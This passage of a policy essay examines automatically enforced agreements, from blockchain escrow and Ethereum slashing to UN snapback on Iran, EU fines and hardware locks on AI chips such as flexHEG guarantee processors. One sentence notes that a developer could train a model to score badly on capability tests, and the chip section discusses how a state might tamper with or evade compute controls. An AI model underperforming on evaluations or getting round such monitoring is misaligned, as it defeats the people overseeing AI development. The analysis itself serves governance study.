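Better oracles would answer part of Lehmann's objection. Garfinkel describes a scheme in which several strangers report tomorrow's temperature and the contract pays those whose figures are close to the median. If the strangers cannot collude, each does best by reporting the truth, because each expects the others to do the same. The scheme suits facts that many people can check for themselves. It would also have suited the Lockerbie escrow, whose triggers were public acts. It would work much less well for a disputed border clash, where the reporters might all depend on the same two or three witnesses and disagree about what counts as an attack.

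### Money that has to be in the machine

Lehmann's other objections concern the money. A vending machine can only pay out coins that are already inside it, and a smart contract can only take funds that the states have deposited in it. It cannot withdraw money from a treasury or seize a ship. Ordinary escrow has the same limit, but a smart contract also requires the deposit to be in a form that exists on the blockchain. Lehmann takes this to mean cryptocurrency, which has an unstable price.

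Ether traded at roughly $4,300 in September 2025. On 1 September 2026, Whale Alert (2026), a site that tracks large transfers, listed it at $2,444.87. A $60 million bond in ether would have shrunk to about $34 million over that year. In the earlier example, where a state would gain $40 million by cheating, its expected loss from cheating would have fallen from $48 million to about $27 million. Cheating would have become profitable without either state doing anything. The parties could agree to top up the bond whenever the price fell, but Iran had a similar duty under the Algiers Accords and stopped fulfilling it.

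Lehmann also asks how a state would obtain billions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency. It could earn new coins by contributing computing power to the network, but at 2024 prices a state that supplied a tenth of Bitcoin's computing power would need about three and a half years to collect $4 billion. Buying coins is more practical, and the carmaker Tesla bought $1.5 billion of Bitcoin in one quarter. The state would still have to expect that it could later sell that much without the price collapsing.

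A stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises to exchange it for a fixed sum of ordinary money, usually one dollar, would deal with most of this. Its price seldom moves much, and the issuer creates new coins for buyers who pay in dollars. But a company then holds the dollars, which brings back the intermediary. Lehmann mentions in a footnote that a single company manages Tether, the largest stablecoin. That company can freeze the coins in any account, and a government with power over the company or its reserves could order it to do so, much as President Carter froze Iran's deposits in 1979. Lehmann thinks the main advantage of a smart treaty is that it puts the money outside any nation's jurisdiction. Two hostile states that used a dollar stablecoin to keep their bond's value steady would give up most of that advantage.

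The accounts are another weak point. Controlling a blockchain account requires a private key, a secret number that works like a password nobody can reset. If East loses its key, the contract will pay any compensation into an account that East cannot use. If the arbiter loses its key, nobody can report a breach, so the bonds no longer deter one. Anyone who stole the arbiter's key could send both stakes to either state.

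Reinsberg describes a reasonable technical answer to this problem, a contract that pays out only when a set number of participants have signed. If North and East appointed five arbiters and required three signatures, they could survive the loss or theft of up to two keys. They would still have to agree on five arbiters, which may be harder than agreeing on one.

Lehmann's remaining objections are less serious. Anyone could read the treaty and see the size of the deposits, which would help hackers choose a target, although he accepts that openness might also build trust. Governments might not want to lend respectability to a currency that their central banks do not control. He concludes that a smart treaty is essentially an escrow account on a blockchain, with few advantages over an ordinary one. He also wonders why states have not used ordinary escrow more often. If a shortage of trustworthy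 banks was not the main obstacle, replacing banks with something more trustworthy will not lead to many more treaties.

### Slashing

Automatic penalties do work on blockchains themselves. Under Ethereum's proof-of-stake system, operators deposit ether to run validators, accounts that use software to propose new blocks of transactions and vote on which blocks are valid. A dishonest validator could vote for two conflicting versions of the ledger, which might help somebody spend the same money twice. The network destroys part of such a validator's deposit and expels it, a penalty known as slashing.

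Ethereum's documentation, *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, lists three offences by validators: signing two different blocks for the same time slot, voting for two candidates for the same block, and casting a vote that "surrounds" an earlier one, which amounts to changing history. Validators sign all their messages, so two contradictory signatures are enough to prove an offence. Another validator earns a small reward for putting the evidence into a new block, where every computer on the network can check it.

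A validator with the standard deposit of 32 ether loses 0.0078125 ether at once, worth about $19 at the price of September 2026. It then loses further small amounts over the 36 days before it can leave. On day 18 it may also incur a correlation penalty, which eth2book.info's *Part 2*, a technical guide by Benjamin Edgington, gives as

**penalty = min(B, 3SB/T)**

Here B is the validator's deposit, S is the total deposits of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after the offence, and T is the total staked on the network. If the slashed validators held 1% of the total, each would lose 3% of its deposit. If they held a third, each would lose its whole deposit. The network could confirm two conflicting ledgers only if validators holding at least a third of the stake broke the rules. The penalty is therefore small for an isolated mistake and rises with the damage a coordinated attack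 could do.

Ethereum slashed 40 validators on 10 September 2025. According to SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025), 39 of them belonged to Ankr, a company that runs validators for customers. During maintenance, Ankr had mistakenly started a second copy of these validators with the same keys, and the two copies signed conflicting votes. Ankr shut the machines down within half an hour of the first alert, but the network had already slashed all 39. The other validator had also double-signed, but SSV Network had not found out how. The losses were small. Despite its title, CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* put one validator's loss at 0.3 ether, then worth about $1,300.

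Error also caused nearly all the other slashings. By mid-2026 the analytics site Rated had counted 573, of which 227 hit people who ran their own validators. As far as Edgington can determine, every slashing except one deliberate attack has come from an operator running the same keys in two places. Attacks would be rare if the penalty deterred them, but their rarity doesn't prove that it does. Edgington complains that the immediate penalty has only punished small operators for setting up their machines badly. Ethereum's developers raised that penalty in stages from 0.25 to 1 ether, according to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*. A later upgrade cut it to its present level.

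Slashing needs no oracle because the offence consists of signatures on the ledger, where the deposit is also held. In a treaty between states, the breach and the deposit are usually both off the ledger. Ethereum can also punish a mistake in the same way as a fraud, because the penalty for a single mistake is so small. A non-aggression treaty would have to impose its full penalty for a single attack, so an innocent state could lose its entire bond because of a false report.

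### The theft that Ethereum reversed

People have overridden automatic execution even on the ledger. In 2016 investors put ether into The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation"), a fund that ran on smart contracts and let its members vote on which projects to finance. Because of an error in its code, the program sent a member's withdrawal before reducing the member's balance. In June an attacker used this error to withdraw the same money repeatedly, and the program, running exactly as written, paid out about $50 million.

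The Ethereum community then had to choose between letting the code's result stand and helping the investors. After weeks of argument, most of the people running the network installed new software that changed the ledger to move the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority objected and kept the original ledger going under the name Ethereum Classic.

Reinsberg notes that nobody had agreed beforehand how to deal with an attack, so the community had to decide ad hoc. He thinks the parties to future contracts could settle such rules in advance. Lehmann draws the more worrying lesson that states would have to trust the people who run the blockchain. The reversal was probably fair to the investors, but it showed that a large enough group of operators can undo a payment the code has made. A state that had just forfeited a bond worth billions would have a strong reason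 to seek another reversal, and it could pressure any operators and developers living under its laws.

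## Can sanctions between states be made automatic?

Governments can make a penalty automatic without a blockchain or a deposit by changing what they vote on. Normally, a penalty takes effect only if a council votes to impose it. Under a reversed decision rule, it takes effect unless the council votes to spare the offender. Governments have used such rules for UN sanctions on Iran and for fines on EU countries that run large deficits. Nuclear strategists considered a more extreme option, a punishment that nobody could stop.

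### Reversing the vote

Suppose a council of 15 members needs ten votes to pass anything. If it votes on whether to punish an offender, any six members can block the penalty by voting no or abstaining. If the penalty instead applies unless the council votes to spare the offender, any six can make sure it goes ahead in the same way. A government may think that a neighbour deserves punishment but not want to vote for it in public, and under the second rule it can support the penalty by abstaining.

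Reversing the voting rule also reverses the effect of a veto. The UN Security Council passes a resolution if at least nine of its 15 members vote for it and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against. One permanent member can therefore protect a state from new sanctions. Under a reversed rule, sanctions take effect unless the Council passes a resolution to spare the state, so one permanent member can bring them into force by vetoing that resolution.

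Since 1995, the World Trade Organization has adopted a ruling in a trade dispute unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. This reversed the earlier rule, which let the losing country block the ruling. But the change did not extend to appointing judges to the appeals body, which still required unanimous agreement. The United States blocked the appointments, and from December 2019 the body had too few judges to hear a case, so a losing government could stall a ruling by appealing. The Security Council made a similar omission with Iran.

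### How snapback works

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the Security Council lifted sanctions that it had imposed since 2006. Western governments wanted a way to restore them without asking Russia and China. The mechanism, known as snapback, is in paragraphs 11 to 13 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015):

1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" of the commitments.
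2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the state that gave notice reports within the 30 days that the problem is resolved, the process stops.
4. Otherwise, unless the Council has adopted the resolution, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

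Vetoing the resolution in step 2 would not have helped Russia, because Russia wanted it to pass. Stalling would not have helped either, since the sanctions return even if the Council never votes.

The first step depends on one government's belief and requires no finding by an inspector or a court. Any of the seven countries in the deal could take it, including Iran itself and Germany, which has no permanent seat on the Council. Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, says in its briefing *Vote on a Draft Resolution regarding the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) that a complaint was supposed to go first to the deal's own dispute procedure, for up to 35 days.

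Resolution 2231 also contained a reversed rule that worked in Iran's favour. A commission of the deal's participants reviewed proposed nuclear sales to Iran, and its recommendations took effect unless the Council rejected them within five working days.

Snapback would restore all the old sanctions or none, and Iran had stated on the record that it would treat their return as grounds to stop complying with the deal. Using snapback to enforce the deal's limits was therefore likely to lead Iran to abandon them. The power to use it would also expire on 18 October 2025.

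### Who counts as a participant?

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. In August 2020 it notified the Security Council that Iran was in breach. Its legal argument, which the United Nations (2020) circulated, was that Resolution 2231 listed it by name as a participant and that leaving the deal could not change the resolution. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, considers the wording unclear, because the list might only identify who was taking part in July 2015.

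Almost every other Council member thought that a country could not leave an agreement and still enforce it. Only the Dominican Republic sided with the United States, according to a memo that Just Security (2020) published. The 30-day clock was automatic, but governments first had to agree that it had started, and the Council's president took no action on the notification. The United States announced that the sanctions were back, other governments carried on as before, and the Biden administration dropped the claim in February 2021.

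### The votes of September 2025

Britain, France and Germany had never left the deal, and they were slow to use snapback. They opened the dispute procedure in January 2020 and then suspended it. International inspectors found that Iran stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments altogether in February 2021, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231* (2025). The three governments waited another four and a half years before using snapback.

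They gave notice on 28 August 2025. By their account, Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit, and had enriched some of it to 60% purity. The deal allowed 3.67%, and weapons need about 90%. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and Iran had then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. The three governments had offered to postpone the October deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Security Council Report pointed out that giving notice by the end of August would also complete the process before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October.

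South Korea, which held the presidency in September, introduced the required resolution. On 19 September four members (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia) voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. A six-month delay that China and Russia had proposed in August failed a week later by the same vote, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned on 28 September under the reversed rule, including a ban on uranium enrichment and restrictions on arms, finance and shipping. Nine votes would also have been just enough to impose sanctions under the ordinary rule, but Russia or China would have vetoed them.

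Iran, Russia and China declared the whole procedure void. They argued that the three European governments had broken their own promises by keeping national sanctions on Iran, and had not completed the dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had opened the dispute procedure in 2020 and that Iran's conduct met the conditions in the resolution. The Europeans have the better case on the text, because paragraph 11 requires only that a participant give notice, whatever that state's own record. Russia appealed to the more general principle that a party that has broken an agreement should not be able to enforce it against the other side.

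Iran's Foreign Ministry also argued that the September votes had shown an "absence of consensus" about the notification. That would be a good objection to an ordinary resolution, but snapback's drafters expected the Council to be divided and designed the mechanism so that sanctions would return if it was.

### What the sanctions changed

Most Council members, including the United States, Britain and France, hold that the sanctions have been legally in force since September 2025, while Russia and China hold that they ended for good on 18 October 2025. UN staff notified member states that the old resolutions applied again, though they had sent no such notice in 2020.

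Governments then acted according to the view they took. The British government told Parliament that it had gone beyond the UN measures by listing 71 more people and organisations. Russia supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, according to an American ambassador quoted by the US government broadcaster VOA. If so, it broke one of the restored resolutions, which Russia does not recognise.

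Russia and China have also obstructed the two bodies that should monitor the sanctions under the restored resolutions, a committee of Council members and a panel of independent experts. The committee's members must agree unanimously on its chair, its reports and its experts. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), in April Russia and China rejected the proposed experts and opposed an update to the sanctions list, and by June the committee still had no chair. The dispute also kept the Council from choosing leaders for its other committees. In *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, Massoud (2026) described this as the longest such delay so far.

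On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the expert panel, although 11 Council members voted for it. The panel's mandate had an end date, so renewing it required an ordinary resolution, which Russia and China could veto. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reported that the panel had existed only on paper that year because the Council had never agreed on its members. The committee survived because it has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. Two weeks after the veto, the United States was seeking a new international body to do the monitoring, while Britain insisted that the sanctions "remain fully in force", according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026).

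The restored sanctions are also difficult to undo. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a settlement. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) pointed out that any UN sanctions relief would have to go through a divided Security Council. Lifting the sanctions takes an ordinary resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could block alone.

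Snapback did not deter Iran from breaking the deal's limits. One reason is that Iran had already lost much of what the deal gave it when the United States restored its own sanctions in 2018, before Iran began breaking the limits. Another is that Iran could reasonably doubt whether the Europeans would ever give notice, since doing so would probably end the deal. In the condition pB > G, both the bond B and the probability p of losing it were therefore lower than one would expect from the automatic clock alone.

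### The EU's fine of zero

EU countries have promised to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national income. In November 2003 France and Germany were over the limit, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked the finance ministers to move a step closer to fines. The proposal failed to win the qualified majority it needed.

After the debt crisis that began in 2009, the EU tried to take this choice away from the ministers. Under rules that came into force in December 2011, the Commission recommends a fine of 0.2% of national income for a euro country that has failed to correct its deficit. The fine stands unless a qualified majority of the other euro countries rejects it within ten days, which takes at least 55% of the countries voting, with at least 65% of their combined population. Supporters of a fine used to need such a majority themselves, but countries with a little over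 35% of the combined population can now block its rejection.

The first serious test came in July 2016, when the finance ministers decided, by an ordinary vote, that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. In 2015, Spain's deficit had been about 5% of national income and Portugal's over 4%. The standard fine would have been more than €2 billion for Spain and about €360 million for Portugal. But the rules let the Commission recommend a smaller fine, or none, if a country gave good reasons or faced exceptional economic circumstances. Both governments asked for leniency, and the Commission recommended a fine of zero. The ministers agreed in August.

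The decision was defensible, because both countries had been through a severe recession and a fine would have increased the deficits it was meant to punish. Still, the reversed vote made it hard for finance ministers to protect a friendly government from a fine, and the Commission protected these two instead. When the EU rewrote its budget rules in 2024, no country had paid a fine for an excessive deficit.

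### Retaliation without a decision

A threat of nuclear retaliation has a severe commitment problem. A country that has lost its cities saves nobody by destroying the enemy's, so its surviving leaders might not retaliate, and an enemy who expects this may attack. Schelling's general answer, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, was that a party can strengthen its position by giving up its freedom to choose. If its opponent can see that it can't back down, the opponent has the last chance to avoid disaster and a strong reason to take it.

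In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn took this reasoning to its limit with an imaginary "doomsday machine". A computer deep underground, connected to sensors all over the United States, would destroy all human life if it detected, say, five nuclear explosions there. Kahn thought the machine had some qualities of a good deterrent, since it was frightening, easy to understand and almost certain to carry out its threat. He rejected it because nobody could control it and a malfunction would kill everyone. He also imagined a version with a published list of lesser acts that the Soviet Union must not commit, which would have made human survival depend on how a computer interpreted each item.

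Some invented figures show how much automation can raise the risk of a mistaken launch. Suppose a warning system produces a false alarm once every ten years on average, and officers recognise 99 false alarms in 100. They would launch by mistake about once in a thousand years. A machine that replaced them and responded to every alarm would do so about once in ten years. Over a 40-year confrontation, the risk of at least one mistaken launch would rise from about 4% to over 98%.

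The gain in deterrence is much smaller. If the enemy previously put the chance of retaliation at one half, automation doubles p in the condition pB > G. But B is the destruction of the enemy's country, and an even chance of that should already outweigh almost any gain from attacking. Automation therefore adds least to deterrence when the penalty is largest, which is also when a mistake does the most harm.

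On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system gave a false alarm of five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he judged that a real attack would involve far more than five. Sunlight on clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

The Soviet Union built something that resembled Kahn's machine. Perimeter, which went into service in 1985, was meant to order retaliation after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, and from researchers who interviewed him and his colleagues. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leaders had to switch it on in a crisis. If it then lost contact with them and its sensors detected nuclear explosions, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets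 that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles. The designers had considered a version without the officers, but the Soviet leadership rejected it.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, even though a system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. According to Yarynich, Perimeter was meant partly to calm the Soviet leaders themselves. If they were sure of retaliating even after their own deaths, they could wait to see whether a warning was real. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still on duty. How it works today, and whether the officers are still part of it, is not publicly known.

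### Which step was automatic?

| | What was automatic | Where people could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Snapback | The legal return of the sanctions after 30 days | Giving notice; accepting the notice as valid; applying the sanctions; appointing monitors |
| EU fines | The ministers' approval, unless a qualified majority objected | Finding a country at fault; recommending a fine above zero |
| Doomsday machine (imaginary) | The decision and the act | Nowhere, once it was switched on |
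| Perimeter | The transfer of authority to launch; the broadcast of orders once the officers fired the rockets | Switching it on; firing the rockets |

Reversed voting makes the legal decision automatic, so opponents of a penalty turn to the steps that still need somebody's consent. Resolution 2231 could have closed some of these gaps. For example, it could have given the expert panel a mandate that lasted until the Council voted to end it, and let experts proposed by UN staff take office unless the Council voted to reject them. Russia and China could not then have blocked the panel by themselves. Russia could still have sent the helicopters, because carrying out a sanction is up to each government.

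## How would an AI chip enforce an agreement?

A hardware lock would apply a penalty inside the machine that its owner was misusing, so governments would not have to carry it out. If North and East agreed to limit the training of AI models, the chips in their data centres could block any computation above the limit, and no council would have to vote. No chip on sale does this for a treaty, although some already contain simpler parts of the design.

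### Why chips are a candidate for locking

Developers train an advanced AI model by running a huge number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, usually thousands of chips at once. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is the best-known designer. The total number of operations, called the training compute, is a rough guide to how capable the model will be.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs a building full of machines and a great deal of power. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips to particular buyers. And operations can be counted, so a rule can set a numerical limit. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world made advanced chips, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated production. If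 those three companies built a lock into their chips, it would reach most new chips, but not those already sold or any that a state made for itself.

Some laws already set limits in terms of compute. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. But developers report this figure themselves, and Ansari found that neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom had an independent technical way to check it. A regulator can fine a company that lies about its figures, but North has no such power over East.

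### Locations, licences and links

The simplest method is a location check. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. Slow cables and network equipment add delay, which can make a chip seem farther away than it is but not nearer. A quick reply to a server in Singapore shows that the chip is near Singapore, but a slow reply proves very little. Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

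Remote attestation lets a chip prove which software it is running, which a check of its location cannot show. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts up, it checks that its basic software carries the manufacturer's signature, then uses the key to sign a report of what it has loaded. Nvidia's H100 already does this, because companies that rent chips in the cloud want proof that nobody else can read their data. Under a treaty, a developer could use the same technique to show that it had run a particular safety test, without handing over the model. The versions that Ansari reviewed did not yet cover jobs that run across several GPUs, and a large training run uses thousands.

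An expiring licence stops the chip, whereas attestation only produces evidence. Ansari describes a design by the engineer James Petrie in which thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, each controlling an essential piece of circuitry. Each block has an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and only a new signed licence can refill it. When the allowance reaches zero, the block shuts off its piece of circuitry and the chip stops working properly. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. In a milder scheme from the research organisation RAND, a chip with an expired licence would keep running at 1% of its normal speed.

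As with snapback, the penalty applies by default, so a government that wants to punish a breach only has to withhold its signature. But an unanswered message or an unrelated dispute could also shut down lawful work.

Another approach would limit the links between chips, because frontier training depends on chips exchanging data very quickly. One proposal would allow fast links only within a fixed group of chips and hold connections outside the group below one gigabyte per second. For a model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers it learns) at two bytes each, sending a full set of updates at that speed takes 20 seconds. Training becomes about 20 times slower if the chips have to do this after every second of work, but the limit hardly matters if they only need to do it once an hour. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of that size across continents over ordinary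 internet connections, which makes this the least promising of the four devices for a long-lasting treaty.

### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

The most ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), combines all these functions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, describes the design. The original concept came from co-author David "davidad" Dalrymple.

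A flexHEG has two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer that sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world and can read the data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds the processor, the AI chip and its memory. The design would be open source so that every party could look for backdoors, and the parties would also monitor the factories that made the device.

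The word "flexible" refers to the rules, which the parties could change by signing an update. A chip's owner or a quorum of states might set its rules. The same hardware could support two kinds of treaty. In a verification-based agreement, the devices prove compliance and states decide how to respond to a breach. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block computations that break the rules. Petrie and colleagues argue that automatic enforcement would help where deterrence fails, for example against terrorists who are indifferent to punishment or powerful states that can resist it.

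### A working day

Suppose North and East have signed a ruleset-based agreement that forbids any training run above 10²⁵ operations unless both approve it. One of North's laboratories has been training a model on 10,000 chips for about four weeks. The run has used 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations so far, and the laboratory paused it overnight for maintenance. Here is what might happen on one of those chips that day.

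When the chip starts up, its guarantee processor checks that both states have signed the rules and that the last update is recent enough. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring an update about every three months, and a processor that had missed one would block the chip from operating.

At nine the laboratory uses the chip to answer questions from users of an existing chatbot. The guarantee processor reads the incoming program and data, finds that the rules permit this kind of work, and allows it without reporting anything to East.

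The training run resumes at ten. A single chip's count of operations is almost useless for enforcing the limit of 10²⁵. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, all 10,000 together reach the limit in 29 days, while one alone would take nearly 800 years. The guarantee processors therefore have to combine their counts over encrypted links, with signatures that show each count came from a genuine device. They can then send East a signed statement that the run is still below the limit, without revealing the exact total or anything about the model.

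The run has 10²³ operations left before it reaches the limit, which will take the cluster just under seven hours. It reaches the limit shortly before five in the afternoon. East has not approved a larger run, so the guarantee processors block further training. Under a verification-based agreement, the processors would have let the run continue and reported the breach, and East would have had to decide how to respond.

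If somebody opens the device's enclosure, sensors detect the intrusion and a circuit wipes the secret keys, so the device can no longer sign statements that the other party would accept. If the parties have chosen the stricter setting, the circuit also blows a large number of microscopic fuses, which permanently disables the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues' design keeps this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

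The circuit would react to a careless technician in the same way as to a spy. A false alarm that destroyed a chip would be like an honest party losing its bond, and the harm would be much greater if a fault hit thousands of chips at once. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, therefore include rare false positives among their 25 design goals. They also want the system to add little to the cost of a data centre. They roughly guess that an acceptable increase would be 1–2% in typical conditions, 5% if regulations require the system, and 20% if it has high-level political support.

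### What the processor can tell about a computation

Enforcement depends on the guarantee processor being able to monitor what the chip is actually doing. Measuring the chip's power use from outside would reveal little, and relying on the chip's own reports would mean trusting a complicated proprietary design. Petrie and Aarne prefer an interlock, which puts the guarantee processor on the path that data takes to and from the chip. There, it can check the traffic directly, without relying on the chip's internal records, and can stop a job by withholding data.

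One way to build an interlock is to modify the network interface controller, the component that connects the chip to the rest of the cluster. Petrie and Aarne think that outside engineers might be able to do this without the chipmaker's help. But Ansari points out that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if that processor handled all its traffic.

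A guarantee processor could use the traffic to count operations and identify the program. It could also compute a fingerprint of the training data, which would let the laboratory prove later which data it had used. Recognising an unfamiliar job is harder. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. That result came from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against an operator trying to disguise the work.

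These measurements don't show what the computation is for. The arithmetic that trains a model to design vaccines looks much like the arithmetic that trains one to design pathogens, and the laboratory may not yet have decided how to use the result. Negotiators therefore have to replace the use they want to prevent with something the processor can check, such as the number of operations or whether a program is on an approved list.

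Testing the model itself would measure its capabilities more directly than counting operations. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chips could run standard tests during training and refuse to continue once the model's score passed a limit. But a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests. Petrie and colleagues describe preventing this as a very difficult open problem, and they also doubt that anyone could list every dangerous capability in advance. A limit on operations is cruder but much easier to check.

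### Could a state open the box?

A government that wanted to break the treaty would have the chips in its own buildings, with skilled engineers and plenty of time. Petrie and colleagues say the enclosure would have to resist such an adversary, but nobody has shown that any enclosure for an AI chip can. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws even in SGX, a simpler Intel technology meant to protect programs from the owner of the computer they run on.

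How much tamper resistance a chip needs depends on what the treaty uses it for. Ansari argues that tampering must be detectable, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, but need not be impossible. Petrie and Aarne accept that standard for agreements that rely on verification. For a promise about future use, however, they say the enclosure must be able to disable the chip before an attacker gets around the rules. Ansari's standard is easier to meet, but it gives up the automatic penalty. After inspectors found a broken seal, governments would still have to decide whether to act, as Britain, France and Germany had to with Iran.

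Evidence of tampering can still deter a state if inspectors examine enough chips. Suppose East has tampered with 1,000 chips, and inspectors pick chips at random so that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being tested. The probability that they test at least one of the bad chips is

**1 − (1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%**

The chance of detection would be under 10% if East had tampered with only 100 chips, and over 99% if it had tampered with 5,000. This favours the inspectors, because a large training run needs many chips. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 chips would take more than nine months to perform 10²⁵ operations, so a state that wanted to finish sooner would have to tamper with several thousand and would almost certainly be caught.

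The formula assumes that inspectors can reach every chip and that a test always recognises tampering. If the test succeeds only half the time, the probability of detecting at least one of 1,000 bad chips falls from 63% to 39%. It would fall to zero if a state could open an enclosure without leaving a trace. This probability is one part of p in the condition pB > G.

### How close the technology is

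Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms by how ready they were in April 2026, using published work and taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems or functional prototypes. Engineers could build "near-term" mechanisms without fundamental research. Those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to a product. The table gives the ratings that matter most for a treaty.

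| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Currently deployable |
| Export controls on chips | Currently deployable |
| Location checks | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Expiring licences checked remotely | Near-term on existing commercial technology; requires R&D to resist states |
| Attestation of what a chip has run | Requires R&D |
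| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Hardware off-switches | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEGs that prove claims about training | Requires R&D |
| Limits on links, built into chips | Speculative |
| Training runs that need several governments' signatures | Speculative |

The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most, such as counting operations on the chip and switching it off, are among the least mature. Most of the deployable ones monitor activity or depend on officials to enforce the rules. Ansari adds that a lock is practical only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, which may no longer be the case by the time the research is done.

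Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but expect that early versions may have weaker security and simpler rules. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add flexHEG hardware to all the leading designs. Older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the full transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts serious work. If that work started in December 2026, the transition would end between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

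The same report sets a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. On the fastest estimate, work on hardware inside the chip that began when the report appeared in April 2025 would have run until the end of 2028, too late to meet that goal. Petrie and Aarne therefore pay particular attention to quicker options. Engineers could fit a guarantee processor to existing machines, or the chipmaker could change the firmware, the low-level software built into the chip, so that the chip needed regular permission to keep running. A regulator could withhold renewal until auditors had seen evidence that the chip's owner had kept the rules. The firmware change would put a hardware lock on existing chips, but the lock would be only as secure as the protections those chips already have.

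### Where practice stands in December 2026

Petrie and colleagues expected two main forces to drive this technology, American export controls and companies' wish to protect their models from theft. So far the controls have produced pressure for location checks. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have been getting around the restrictions. In May 2025 eight members of the House of Representatives from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require companies such as Nvidia to build in a way to verify where exported chips are, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Two sources told Reuters that Google already tracked the AI chips in its own data centres.

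A House committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its central requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), is that within a year of the bill becoming law, exported chips must have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. The Commerce Department could choose the method, such as signals from the chip or periodic audits at the buyer's premises. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects that audits should come at random or at very short notice, because otherwise a buyer can move chips before the auditors arrive.

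The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the story. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and says that prototypes already work on H100 chips.

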